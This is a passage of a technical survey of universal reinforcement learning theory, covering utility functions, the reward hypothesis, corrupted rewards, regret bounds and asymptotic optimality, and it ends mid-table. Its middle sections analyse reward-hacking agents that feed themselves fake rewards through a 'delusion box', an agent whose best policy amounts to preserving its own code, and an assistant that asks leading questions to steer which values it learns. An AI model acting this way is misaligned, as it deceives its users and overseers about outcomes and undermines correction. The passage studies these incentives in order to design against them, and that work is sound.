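| Utility of finite histories | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\sum_k \gamma_k u(h_{1:k})\big]$ | Bounded $u$, summable discount |
| Utility of infinite histories | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[u(h_{1:\infty})\big]$ | Continuous $u$ |
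| Utility of hidden states | $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\sum_k \gamma_k u(\nu,s_k)\big]$ | One bound on $u$ for all environments, summable discount |

The conditions also assume finite sets of actions and percepts and an interaction that never stops. If the environment is unknown, we can replace $\nu$ with the Bayes mixture in the first three rows. In the last row we have to write out the sum, because the utility depends on the true environment.

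### Utilities of histories

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define value using a utility function on finite histories and recover ordinary rewards by setting $u(h_{1:k}) = r_k$. Conversely, because percepts may depend on the whole history, we can include $u(h_{1:k})$ in each percept as its reward and get another ordinary environment. If $u$ is bounded and computable, this environment is in AIXI's class whenever the original one is. The Bellman equation, the existence theorem, Pareto optimality and on-policy value convergence therefore carry over.

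Aslanides and colleagues warn that an optimal policy may not exist if $u$ is unbounded above. One utility in their survey, $-\log \xi(h_{1:t})$, measures how improbable the agent found its percepts and has no upper bound. If an agent watches flips of a coin it knows to be fair, each flip adds one bit, so the utility after $k$ steps is $k$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 90. With the power weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the total is infinite even if the agent wastes a million steps before it starts to watch, so the agent has no basis for choosing between wasting those steps and watching from the start.

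*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the sum with any continuous utility of infinite histories. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any given tolerance. The Bellman equation survives without its reward term:

$$V^*(h) = \max_a \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)\,V^*(hae)$$

Its derivation still requires policy-independence. Pareto optimality carries over too, because value is still linear in the environment.

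On-policy value convergence also remains true, but it becomes almost trivial. A longer history leaves less of the utility undecided, so the agent's estimate and the true value approach the same number even if all the agent's hypotheses are wrong. Discounted reward avoids this problem because dividing by $\Gamma_t$ rescales the remaining reward. A general utility has no $\Gamma_t$, and therefore no effective horizon.

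### What a sum of rewards can express

In his 2004 reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton claimed that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. We can test this by asking when rewards can reproduce someone's preferences between lotteries over histories.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem says that preferences maximize the expectation of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

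1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (This concerns lotteries and is a different condition from the continuity of $u$ above.)

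*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, for when that utility is a sum of rewards. Let $t$ be a transition, meaning one step of the interaction, and let $t\cdot A$ mean that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. Each transition has a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the person must be indifferent between two lotteries. One yields $t\cdot A$ with probability $1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and otherwise B. The other yields $t\cdot B$ with the same probability and otherwise A. If we set their expected utilities equal and rearrange, we get

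$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

In other words, putting the same step before A and B multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed factor, whatever A and B are. To see why this produces rewards, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The equation then becomes

$$u(t\cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

So $u(t)$ acts as the reward for the transition. The paper's theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they amount to maximizing the expected sum of these rewards, with a discount that may vary between transitions.

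A simple goal can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a player only wants each lever to have paid at least once, so utility is 1 if both have paid and 0 otherwise. "L pays" and "R pays" each have utility 0, so the equation gives 0 for one followed by the other, but the player's utility is 1, and therefore no reward for individual transitions can express this goal.

A reward that depends on the history can, for instance by arriving only when the second lever pays for the first time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that results about rewards and preferences typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't apply to history-based agents. In fact, rewards that depend on the history can express every continuous utility of infinite histories. Let $\underline{u}(h)$ be the lowest utility among all infinite continuations of $h$, and set

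$$r_k = \frac{\underline{u}(h_{1:k}) - \underline{u}(h_{<k})}{\gamma_k}$$

The discounted rewards add up to $u(h_{1:\infty})$ minus a constant, so both objectives rank all policies identically. But the rewards may be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9, an increase of 1 in $\underline{u}$ at step 45 requires a reward of about 115, and the same increase at a later step requires a larger one. A theorem that assumes bounded rewards may therefore not apply to the translated problem.

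Other preferences can't be represented by any reward or utility function. A parent with one prize and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the prize to either child directly. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed both. This preference violates the independence axiom, and making the reward depend on more of the history doesn't help unless the outcomes include how the parent chose.

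### Hidden states that no data can reveal

A utility function defined on histories assigns the same value to two worlds if they produce the same percepts. A designer who cares about what actually happens may want to distinguish these worlds, but the agent can't tell them apart from its data.

In a constructed example, pressing L always displays "coin delivered". If the machine is honest, the coin reaches a charity and the utility is 1. If the machine is crooked, the operator keeps the coin and the utility is −1. Pressing R always displays "no coin" and has a utility of 0.2 on both machines.

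Every percept has the same probability under both machines after every history and action, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio never changes. If the honest machine has prior weight $p$, each press of L has expected utility $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The agent prefers L if $p$ is above 0.6.

An agent that starts with a probability of 0.7 that the machine is honest presses L forever and expects 0.4 per press. If the machine is crooked, each press is worth −1. An agent that starts at 0.5 presses R forever, even if the machine is honest and L would be worth 0.8 more than R. Exploration can't correct either agent, because no action produces different observations on the two machines.

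With AIXI's prior, the agent's choice can depend on the universal machine. If these are the only two hypotheses and the program for the crooked machine is 3 bits longer than the program for the honest one, the honest machine has a weight of 8/9 and the agent presses L. On a universal machine where the crooked program is 3 bits shorter, the honest machine has a weight of 1/9 and the agent presses R. More data never reduce the universal machine's influence here, although they do in prediction.

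On-policy value convergence therefore fails for utilities of hidden states, even though the true environment is in the class and the agent predicts every percept correctly. The existence theorem and Pareto optimality still hold, since both proofs use each environment's values directly. To plan, the agent can average the utility over everything it considers possible after a history $h$. This average is an ordinary utility of finite histories, but it depends on the prior. Theorems about learning then apply to the average, not to the true utility.

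### The delusion box

The main reason to consider hidden states is that an agent may be able to produce its own percepts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" between the agent and an inner environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program $d_t$ for the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

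The box satisfies all the interface assumptions. The program is part of the action, so the box and the inner environment together form an ordinary environment whose percepts depend only on past actions and percepts. Theorems about reward maximization therefore apply in full, even to an agent that feeds itself rewards.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that share a prior $\rho$ and a planning rule but differ in what they value:

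| Agent | Utility | Which steps count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet a goal, at most once | All, with weights that halve each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation predicted correctly | The next $m$ steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, so improbable histories are best | Only the step $m$ steps ahead | Not consistently |

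The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box when $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and may use it at lower values of $p$. For $\bar r = 0.7$, this threshold is about 0.77.

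The goal-seeking agent can fake success because its goal depends only on observations. If the box can display a successful sequence in 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, faking it is better once the box's probability exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its observations correctly. It makes many wrong predictions while learning the details of a complex world. It makes fewer while learning that the world contains some delusion box, because all environments with a box together have more prior weight than the true one alone. Once the agent is convinced that a box exists, it can program the box to produce a predictable sequence and stop making errors.

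The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out environments. It learns nothing new about the inner environment from what it programs into the box, so it has a reason not to use the box.

Ring and Orseau argue informally and call their claims "statements" rather than theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the delusion box exists, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try the box. Their argument about knowledge-seeking concerns an agent that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not show, that a learning agent would behave similarly.

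*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the knowledge-seeking result also requires a box that can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. Otherwise the agent could keep gaining utility from noise. Aslanides and colleagues describe a utility function that avoids this by rewarding information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

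To compare the two, suppose the agent has one step left. It can toss a fair coin or press L on a machine that pays with probability 0.7 or 0.4, which it considers equally likely:

| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Press L | 0.993 bits | 0.067 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise tosses the coin, though it already knows everything about it. An agent that seeks information presses L.

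Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, which does violate the interface assumptions. They consider a special case where the only possible replacement is a simple program that always shows itself a reward of 0. The original agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

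### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tries to remove the incentive for delusion by scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent goes through three steps:

1. It learns the most probable model of its history, $\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$. The candidates $q$ are random programs with hidden states, and shorter programs have higher prior weight.
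2. It looks in the model for whatever the designer's description refers to. For example, the utility might be 1 when a named person is healthy, so the model must contain that person and a variable for their health.
3. It averages the utility over the hidden-state sequences $z$ that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the bit's next value. It can watch the bit, or use a delusion box to set its own observation. If it watches, it gets three guesses in four right and has an even chance on the fourth, so it earns an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 per step. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the bit and earns an average of 0.5. The agent leaves the box off because it needs accurate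 beliefs to choose well.

This works only if the history includes actions, because an agent that remembers turning on the box can attribute the resulting observations to the box and not to the world.

Hibbard also proves that such an agent won't rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can't read or write the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof also applies to other utility functions, so a reward-maximizing agent would keep its objective and keep using the delusion box.

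Hibbard acknowledges that he has two worked examples and no theorem for a broad class of agents. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it, further observation has no value, so the agent no longer has that reason to avoid the box. The designer's description may also match nothing in the learned model, or match several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match, but AIXI's reward signal doesn't require this assumption about the environment.

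Using only the most probable model causes a further problem. If the agent gives the honest coin machine a weight of 0.55, L's average value over both machines is 0.1, less than R's 0.2. Hibbard's rule ignores the crooked machine, so it assigns L a value of 1.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds to worries about wrong models by arguing that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a good answer for errors that show up in experience, but not for the crooked machine, where an agent that believes the machine is honest never makes a wrong prediction yet gets the utility of every press wrong.

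### Learning which utility is right

Daniel Dewey proposed another approach in 2011. As Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on the behavior it observes. The utility of a history is then an average:

$$u(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

This is again a utility function over histories, so an optimal policy exists under the usual conditions. But the result depends on how $P(U \mid h)$ treats evidence that the agent can influence.

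Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether its user wants an easy job, which it can always do, or a hard one, which it manages 20% of the time. Both are equally likely, and utility is 1 if the assistant succeeds at the job the user wants and 0 otherwise. If the assistant asks a neutral question and gets a truthful answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It could also ask a leading question to which every user answers "the easy one". If $P(U \mid h)$ gives probability 1 to the easy job after this answer, the expected utility is 1, so the assistant asks the leading question. If $P(U \mid h)$ still gives each job probability 0.5, the assistant's best option after the leading question is to do the easy job, with expected utility 0.5, so it asks the neutral question instead.

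Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analyzes when agents that learn their values have an incentive to manipulate the learning process, and describes an "indifferent" agent without this incentive. In the example, proper Bayesian updating about a fixed fact is enough to remove the incentive, because the probability of "easy" must then average 0.5 whatever question the assistant asks. Still, the designer must correctly specify how answers relate to what users want, and the agent can't check that specification from its data.

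The agent might also resist learning. In the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading*, one participant compares it to a Go program that limits its own future options because its later version will evaluate moves the "wrong" way. Another asks why a value learner would care about keeping its current values. The formula supports the second participant's doubt if the agent scores complete histories with the probabilities it will have at the end, because it then already plans with its later values. If it scores the future with its current probabilities, its current and later versions conflict in the same way as those of an agent with inconsistent discounting.

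### When the reward itself may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) keeps the reward in the percept but distinguishes it from the true reward the designer cares about. In each state of an MDP, a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. The agent receives only the observed reward, but we judge its performance by the true reward.

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. This is because any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world with the same transitions and observed rewards, but with each true reward $r$ replaced by $1 - r$.

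1. A policy receives the same percepts in both worlds, so it behaves identically. If its expected true reward over $n$ steps is $G$ in the original, it is $n - G$ in the mirror world.
2. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can achieve in the original. The policy's regret there, meaning its loss compared with the best policy, is $M - G$.
3. The best total in the mirror world is $n - m$, so the policy's regret there is $(n - m) - (n - G) = G - m$.
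4. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more.

The worst possible policy has a regret of $M - m$, so no policy can guarantee less than half that regret. If totals over ten steps can range from 0 to 10, every policy has a regret of at least 5 in one of the two worlds.

The paper's example is a robot that observes high reward when it stands in the shower. That reward may be corrupt, and the true reward there may be low. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be corrupt and the shower's reward may be correct. The two machines with the coin display pose the same problem, with the coin's true destination in place of the true reward.

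To avoid the theorem's conclusion, we need an assumption that excludes some of the mirror worlds. One option is to assume that the robot can check the reward independently, by visiting a service desk that always reports the shower's true reward. The report would differ between the shower's original and mirror worlds, so the robot could tell them apart. But the robot has to assume that the desk is reliable, because a world where the desk is also corrupt could produce the same data.

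Another option is to limit how many states are corrupt. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, at most five of them are corrupt, and the robot can stay in any state it chooses. If it picks one of the 100 at random, its expected true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 per step. If it picks the state with the highest observed reward, that state may be one of the corrupt five and have a true reward of 0.

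## Reading a regret bound

Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. For an environment $\mu$ and $T$ steps, Leike defines it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

The rewards are undiscounted. On the original two-lever machine, always pressing L earns 0.7 per press and tossing a coin earns 0.55, so the coin-tosser's regret is 150 after 1,000 presses and keeps growing in proportion to $T$. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by $T$ goes to zero, which means the policy's average reward approaches the best possible. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it.

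*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regret from sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs before it can produce a nearly optimal policy. Regret also counts the reward the learner loses while learning.

### What another policy would have earned

An agent's records contain information only about the second term of the definition. The first term is the expected reward of a policy that the agent may never have followed. Any estimate of the first term from those records relies on policy-independence.

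Take the Newcomb problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability $p$ with which the player takes one box. We can compute regret in two ways. One holds the chance of a full box fixed at $p$ and asks what always two-boxing would have earned. The other evaluates every policy in the environment it produces, where always one-boxing is best:

| Probability of one-boxing | Regret with the chance of a full box held fixed | Regret with each policy in its own environment |
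|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 99,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 999,000 |

The two measures rank the players in opposite orders. A learner that reduces the first kind of regret to zero ends up with the worst policy in the table.

### Standard regret and policy regret

A similar problem occurs in ordinary environments whose responses depend on past actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) study a player who repeatedly chooses an action against an opponent. Before the game, the opponent fixes a rule for each round that sets the player's loss based on all the player's actions so far. The opponent responds only to actions, so policy-independence holds.

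Write $r_t(a_{1:t})$ for the reward in round $t$, and compare the player with someone who always takes the same action $a$. Standard regret keeps the player's past actions and replaces only the current one. Policy regret reruns the whole game:

$$\text{standard:}\quad \max_a\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_{1:t-1},a) - r_t(a_{1:t})\Big]$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\ldots,a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_{1:t})\Big]$$

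Suppose L pays 1 and R pays 0, but after any press of R, the next press of either lever pays nothing. A player who always presses R earns nothing. With the past presses held fixed, L would have paid 1 in the first round and 0 in every later one, so standard regret is 1 however long the game lasts. Pressing L in all $T$ rounds would have earned $T$, so policy regret is $T$. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low standard regret by lowering the payoffs of the actions it is compared with.

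If rewards depend only on the current action, standard regret and policy regret are equal. Otherwise, standard regret compares the player's rewards with what other actions would have earned if the opponent had still reacted to the original ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), which calls the standard measure "external regret", also finds no natural interpretation for it against an opponent that adapts.

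The distinction matters for MDPs too. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) note that some earlier work measured regret along the states the learner visits. They instead compare the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path through the states. If only the next reward counts, a learner that always takes the highest immediate reward has no regret along the states it visits, even if it never moves to the states where rewards are high.

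### Opponents with long and short memories

Arora and colleagues prove that for every player, some opponent with unbounded memory causes policy regret that grows in proportion to $T$. The proof is short:

1. Choose an action $y$ that the player takes first with probability $p > 0$. With two levers, we can always find one with $p \ge 1/2$.
2. Let the first round cost nothing.
3. In every later round, let the loss be 1 if the player's first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise.

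The player's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while someone who always takes another action loses nothing. Standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round.

The result is different if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues convert an algorithm with low standard regret into one with low policy regret by dividing the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds. The player repeats one action throughout a batch, and the algorithm then receives the batch's average loss as if it were a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch can depend on earlier batches. In the others, the player gets exactly what it would have got by taking that action since the start of the game. If the original algorithm has standard regret $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

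$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

If $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$ and $m = 1$, the bound for a million rounds in batches of 100 is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 2% of the largest possible loss. In general, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ becomes policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

Both theorems compare the player only with competitors that always take the same action. This strengthens the negative result, since the player fails even against weak competitors, but weakens the positive one. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the player presses a different lever from last time. A competitor that always presses the same lever earns nothing, so a player who chooses between two levers by coin toss has negative policy regret, despite earning only half as much as one who alternates. Leike's definition avoids this problem by allowing every policy as a competitor.

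### The two-world trap

The opponent in the negative result depends on the player's first-action probabilities, but two fixed worlds are enough to make low regret impossible. In an example Leike takes from Hutter's 2005 book, one world gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent first presses lever L and 0 forever if it first presses lever R. In the other world, the levers are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

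Suppose a policy presses L first with probability $p$. Its later actions don't affect its reward, so in the first world it earns $pT$ on average and its regret is $(1-p)T$. In the second world its regret is $pT$. The two regrets add up to $T$, so every policy loses at least $T/2$, half the attainable total, in at least one of the two worlds. A policy that chooses its first press with a fair coin loses exactly half in both.

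The agent learns which world it is in from its first reward, and from then on it can predict every percept correctly. But by then it is too late to use the information, because after the first press both levers always give the same reward. For the same reason, its standard regret is at most 1.

Both worlds are computable, so they belong to AIXI's environment class. This means no agent can guarantee sublinear regret across that class, regardless of its prior or how it explores.

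### How MDP theory rules out traps

Regret bounds for MDPs assume that the agent can get back from its mistakes. The usual measure of how long this takes is the diameter. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. The diameter $D$ is the largest of these averages:

$$D = \max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big]$$

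An MDP is communicating if its diameter is finite. It is ergodic if every policy eventually reaches every state, which is a much stronger condition. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) uses a weaker one. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Some constructed examples show the differences:

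| Process | Strongest class it belongs to | Diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, and every action leads to a random one | Ergodic | 2 |
| Two rooms, and the agent can stay or try a door that opens one time in 20 | Communicating | 20 |
| The same two rooms, entered through a hall to which the agent can't return | Weakly communicating | Infinite |
| The two-world trap, in either world | None of these | Infinite |

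The second process isn't ergodic because an agent that always stays never sees the other room. The third has an infinite diameter, but leaving the hall does no harm. (Leike's thesis uses "weakly communicating" for what the MDP literature calls communicating.)

With histories as states, the diameter is always infinite. For environments without Markov states, a condition called recoverability takes over this role.

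### The UCRL2 bound in numbers

The algorithm UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues, has a regret bound for every communicating MDP. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the mean reward and the transition probabilities for each state and action from the data so far.
2. Collect all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given these estimates.
3. Find the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, and compute a nearly optimal policy for it.
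4. Follow this policy until the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, then start again.

This is optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic MDP is accurate, the policy earns a high reward. If it isn't, following the policy produces data that correct it.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The learner must know the states and actions, but not the diameter. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the comparison is with $T$ times the optimal average reward.

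Let's evaluate the bound for 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, with $\delta = 0.05$. The factor $34DS$ is 6,800. After a million steps, the square root is $\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000 \times 16.8}$, or about 8,200, so the bound is about 56 million. But a learner can't lose more than 1 million in a million steps, so the bound gives no information:

| Steps | Bound on regret | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|
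| 1 million | 56 million | 56 |
| 100 million | 629 million | 6.3 |
| 4.7 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 75 billion | 0.075 |

The bound first drops below the largest possible loss after about 4.7 billion steps. At one step per second, this takes almost 150 years.

UCRL2 may do far better than its bound. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows how much any algorithm must lose in the worst case. For every algorithm, some MDP with the given $S$, $A$ and $D$ causes an expected regret of at least

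$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$$

The lower bound requires at least 10 states and 10 actions, $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and $T \ge DSA$, so it doesn't cover our example with 4 actions. With 10 actions instead, the lower bound is 671 after a million steps, while the upper bound is 88 million. Most of this gap comes from the constants 34 and 0.015. The difference in how the bounds depend on $D$ and $S$ contributes a factor of only $\sqrt{DS}$, or about 14.

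Later work closed the gap in $D$ and $S$. According to *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024), an algorithm from 2019 achieved regret of order $\sqrt{H^*SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, but it could not be run efficiently. The bias span $H^*$ is the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states under optimal play. It is never larger than the diameter, and it remains finite in weakly communicating MDPs. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* aims to reach this order with a practical algorithm. If $H^* = 20$, the formula gives about 28,000 for our example after a million steps. This figure omits the constant and the logarithms, so it isn't a guarantee, but it suggests that much of the 56 million comes from the analysis.

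A finite diameter rules out only permanent traps. Suppose both outcomes of the two-world trap return the agent to the start with probability one in a million at each step. The MDP is now communicating, with three states, two actions and a diameter of about a million. The UCRL2 bound applies, but it becomes informative only after about $9 \times 10^{17}$ steps. A learner that knew the layout could switch levers after its first return and lose about a million in reward.

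Using recent history as the state does not help much either. Arora and colleagues note that the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the memory. If a two-lever machine responds to the last ten presses and payouts, there are about a million possible states. Replacing a ten-step record takes at least ten steps, so the diameter is at least 10. Even with a diameter of exactly 10, the bound would be uninformative for the first $10^{19}$ steps.

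### What a reset assumes

Many regret bounds instead assume that the interaction is divided into $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, each beginning in a fresh starting state, so no trap is permanent. In the two-world trap, a learner can press L in the first episode and lose at most $H$. It then knows which lever is better and has no further regret.

Regret is therefore redefined to compare the learner with the best policy from each episode's starting state and add up the differences. The learner's actions cannot affect where later episodes begin. For a physical robot, this assumes that someone repairs or replaces it whenever an episode damages it.

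Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret in this setting as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the total number of steps. The diameter doesn't appear because a mistake can lose at most the reward from the rest of the episode. Applying this formula to a system that runs without resets leaves out the reward lost while recovering from a mistake, which may be infinite.

The word "episode" doesn't always imply a reset. In UCRL2, an episode is a period between changes of policy, and the agent starts each one in the state where the last one ended.

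### Bounds for a particular process

The bounds so far cover the worst MDP of a given size. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, ask how much a learner must lose in a particular MDP $M$. They prove that the regret of every consistent learner is at least

$$K(M)\log T + o(\log T)$$

where the last term becomes negligible compared with $\log T$ as $T$ grows. A learner is consistent if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ in every MDP of the class under consideration. This excludes a player who always presses L, who has no regret on the original two-lever machine but linear regret on its mirror image.

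The constant $K(M)$ is the least regret needed to rule out every MDP that looks the same under optimal play but has different optimal policies. On the two-lever machine, always pressing L never reveals whether R pays more than 0.7. Each press of R adds 0.3 to the expected regret and provides about 0.192 units of evidence against that possibility (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between payout rates of 0.4 and 0.7). So $K$ is 0.3/0.192, or about 1.56. After a million presses, the leading term is about 22, or the regret from about 72 presses of R.

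The constant $K$ depends on what the learner knows beforehand. If the learner knows that the machine is either the original or its mirror image, it can find out which by pressing only L, and $K$ is zero.

Most earlier bounds of this kind required ergodic MDPs, where every policy keeps visiting every state. Boone and Maillard require only a finite, communicating MDP, with average reward as the objective. The learner must therefore also plan how to reach the states it needs to check, which makes computing $K(M)$ NP-hard in general, even if $M$ is known.

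*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) presents an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound to first order in all communicating MDPs. The algorithm needs no resets, but it assumes a known, finite set of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a mild condition on the class of MDPs. Boone also gives an example in which UCRL2 doesn't match the bound. Two states have equally good actions for staying put, but moving between them earns no reward. A learner must keep checking both states, and UCRL2 moves between them too often.

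The match holds only in the limit, and it may take a very large number of presses to get close. Suppose one lever pays with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.499. $K$ is then about 500, and after a million presses the leading term is about 6,900. But a player who always pressed the worse lever would lose only 1,000, so the formula doesn't yet describe what learners must lose. If both levers paid with probability 0.5, $K$ would drop from about 500 to zero. Boone gives a similar example and has to smooth out such jumps, because his algorithm estimates $K$ from noisy data.

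### A bound without the episode length

Regret bounds for episodic problems usually grow with the episode length $H$. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, remove this dependence entirely. After $K$ episodes, the regret of their algorithm is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$$

up to logarithms of quantities other than $H$. The first term matches the known lower bound. The result assumes a finite MDP with the same transition probabilities at every step, and a fresh start for every episode. The learner must know the reward function. Rewards can't be negative, and the total for an episode can't exceed 1.

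The last condition determines the units. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, we have to divide rewards by $H$ before applying the bound and multiply the resulting regret by $H$ afterward. The bound in the original units therefore has an extra factor of $H$, the episode length.

The second term determines when the bound becomes useful. With 10 states and 4 actions, it is 6.4 billion, even ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner can lose at most 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for the first 6.4 billion episodes. Zhou and colleagues compare it with an earlier bound of order $\sqrt{SAK\log H} + S^2A\log H$, whose second term is only about 5,500 for episodes of a million steps. That term would reach 6.4 billion only if $\log H$ were 16 million, so the older bound becomes informative far sooner for any realistic episode length.

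## Testing for asymptotic optimality without the Markov assumption

No agent can guarantee sublinear regret across AIXI's class of environments, because the class contains the two-world trap. A weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, is for the agent to eventually act as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. Leike compares eight notions of optimality and concludes that only this one is both nontrivial and objective in general environments.

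### Three kinds of convergence

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and suppose that the policy $\pi$ has produced the history $h_{<t}$. The value gap is what the agent would gain by switching to the best policy for $\mu$ from this point on:

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if $\Delta_t \to 0$, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k$ goes to 0. For randomized policies and environments, the convergence must hold with probability 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike et al., 2016) also considers optimality in mean, which requires $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$. In each case, the policy must meet the condition in every environment of the class.

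Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Three players on the original two-lever machine, where L is the better lever, show the differences. The discount factor is 0.9:

| Player | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses R with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, otherwise L | Yes | Yes | Yes |
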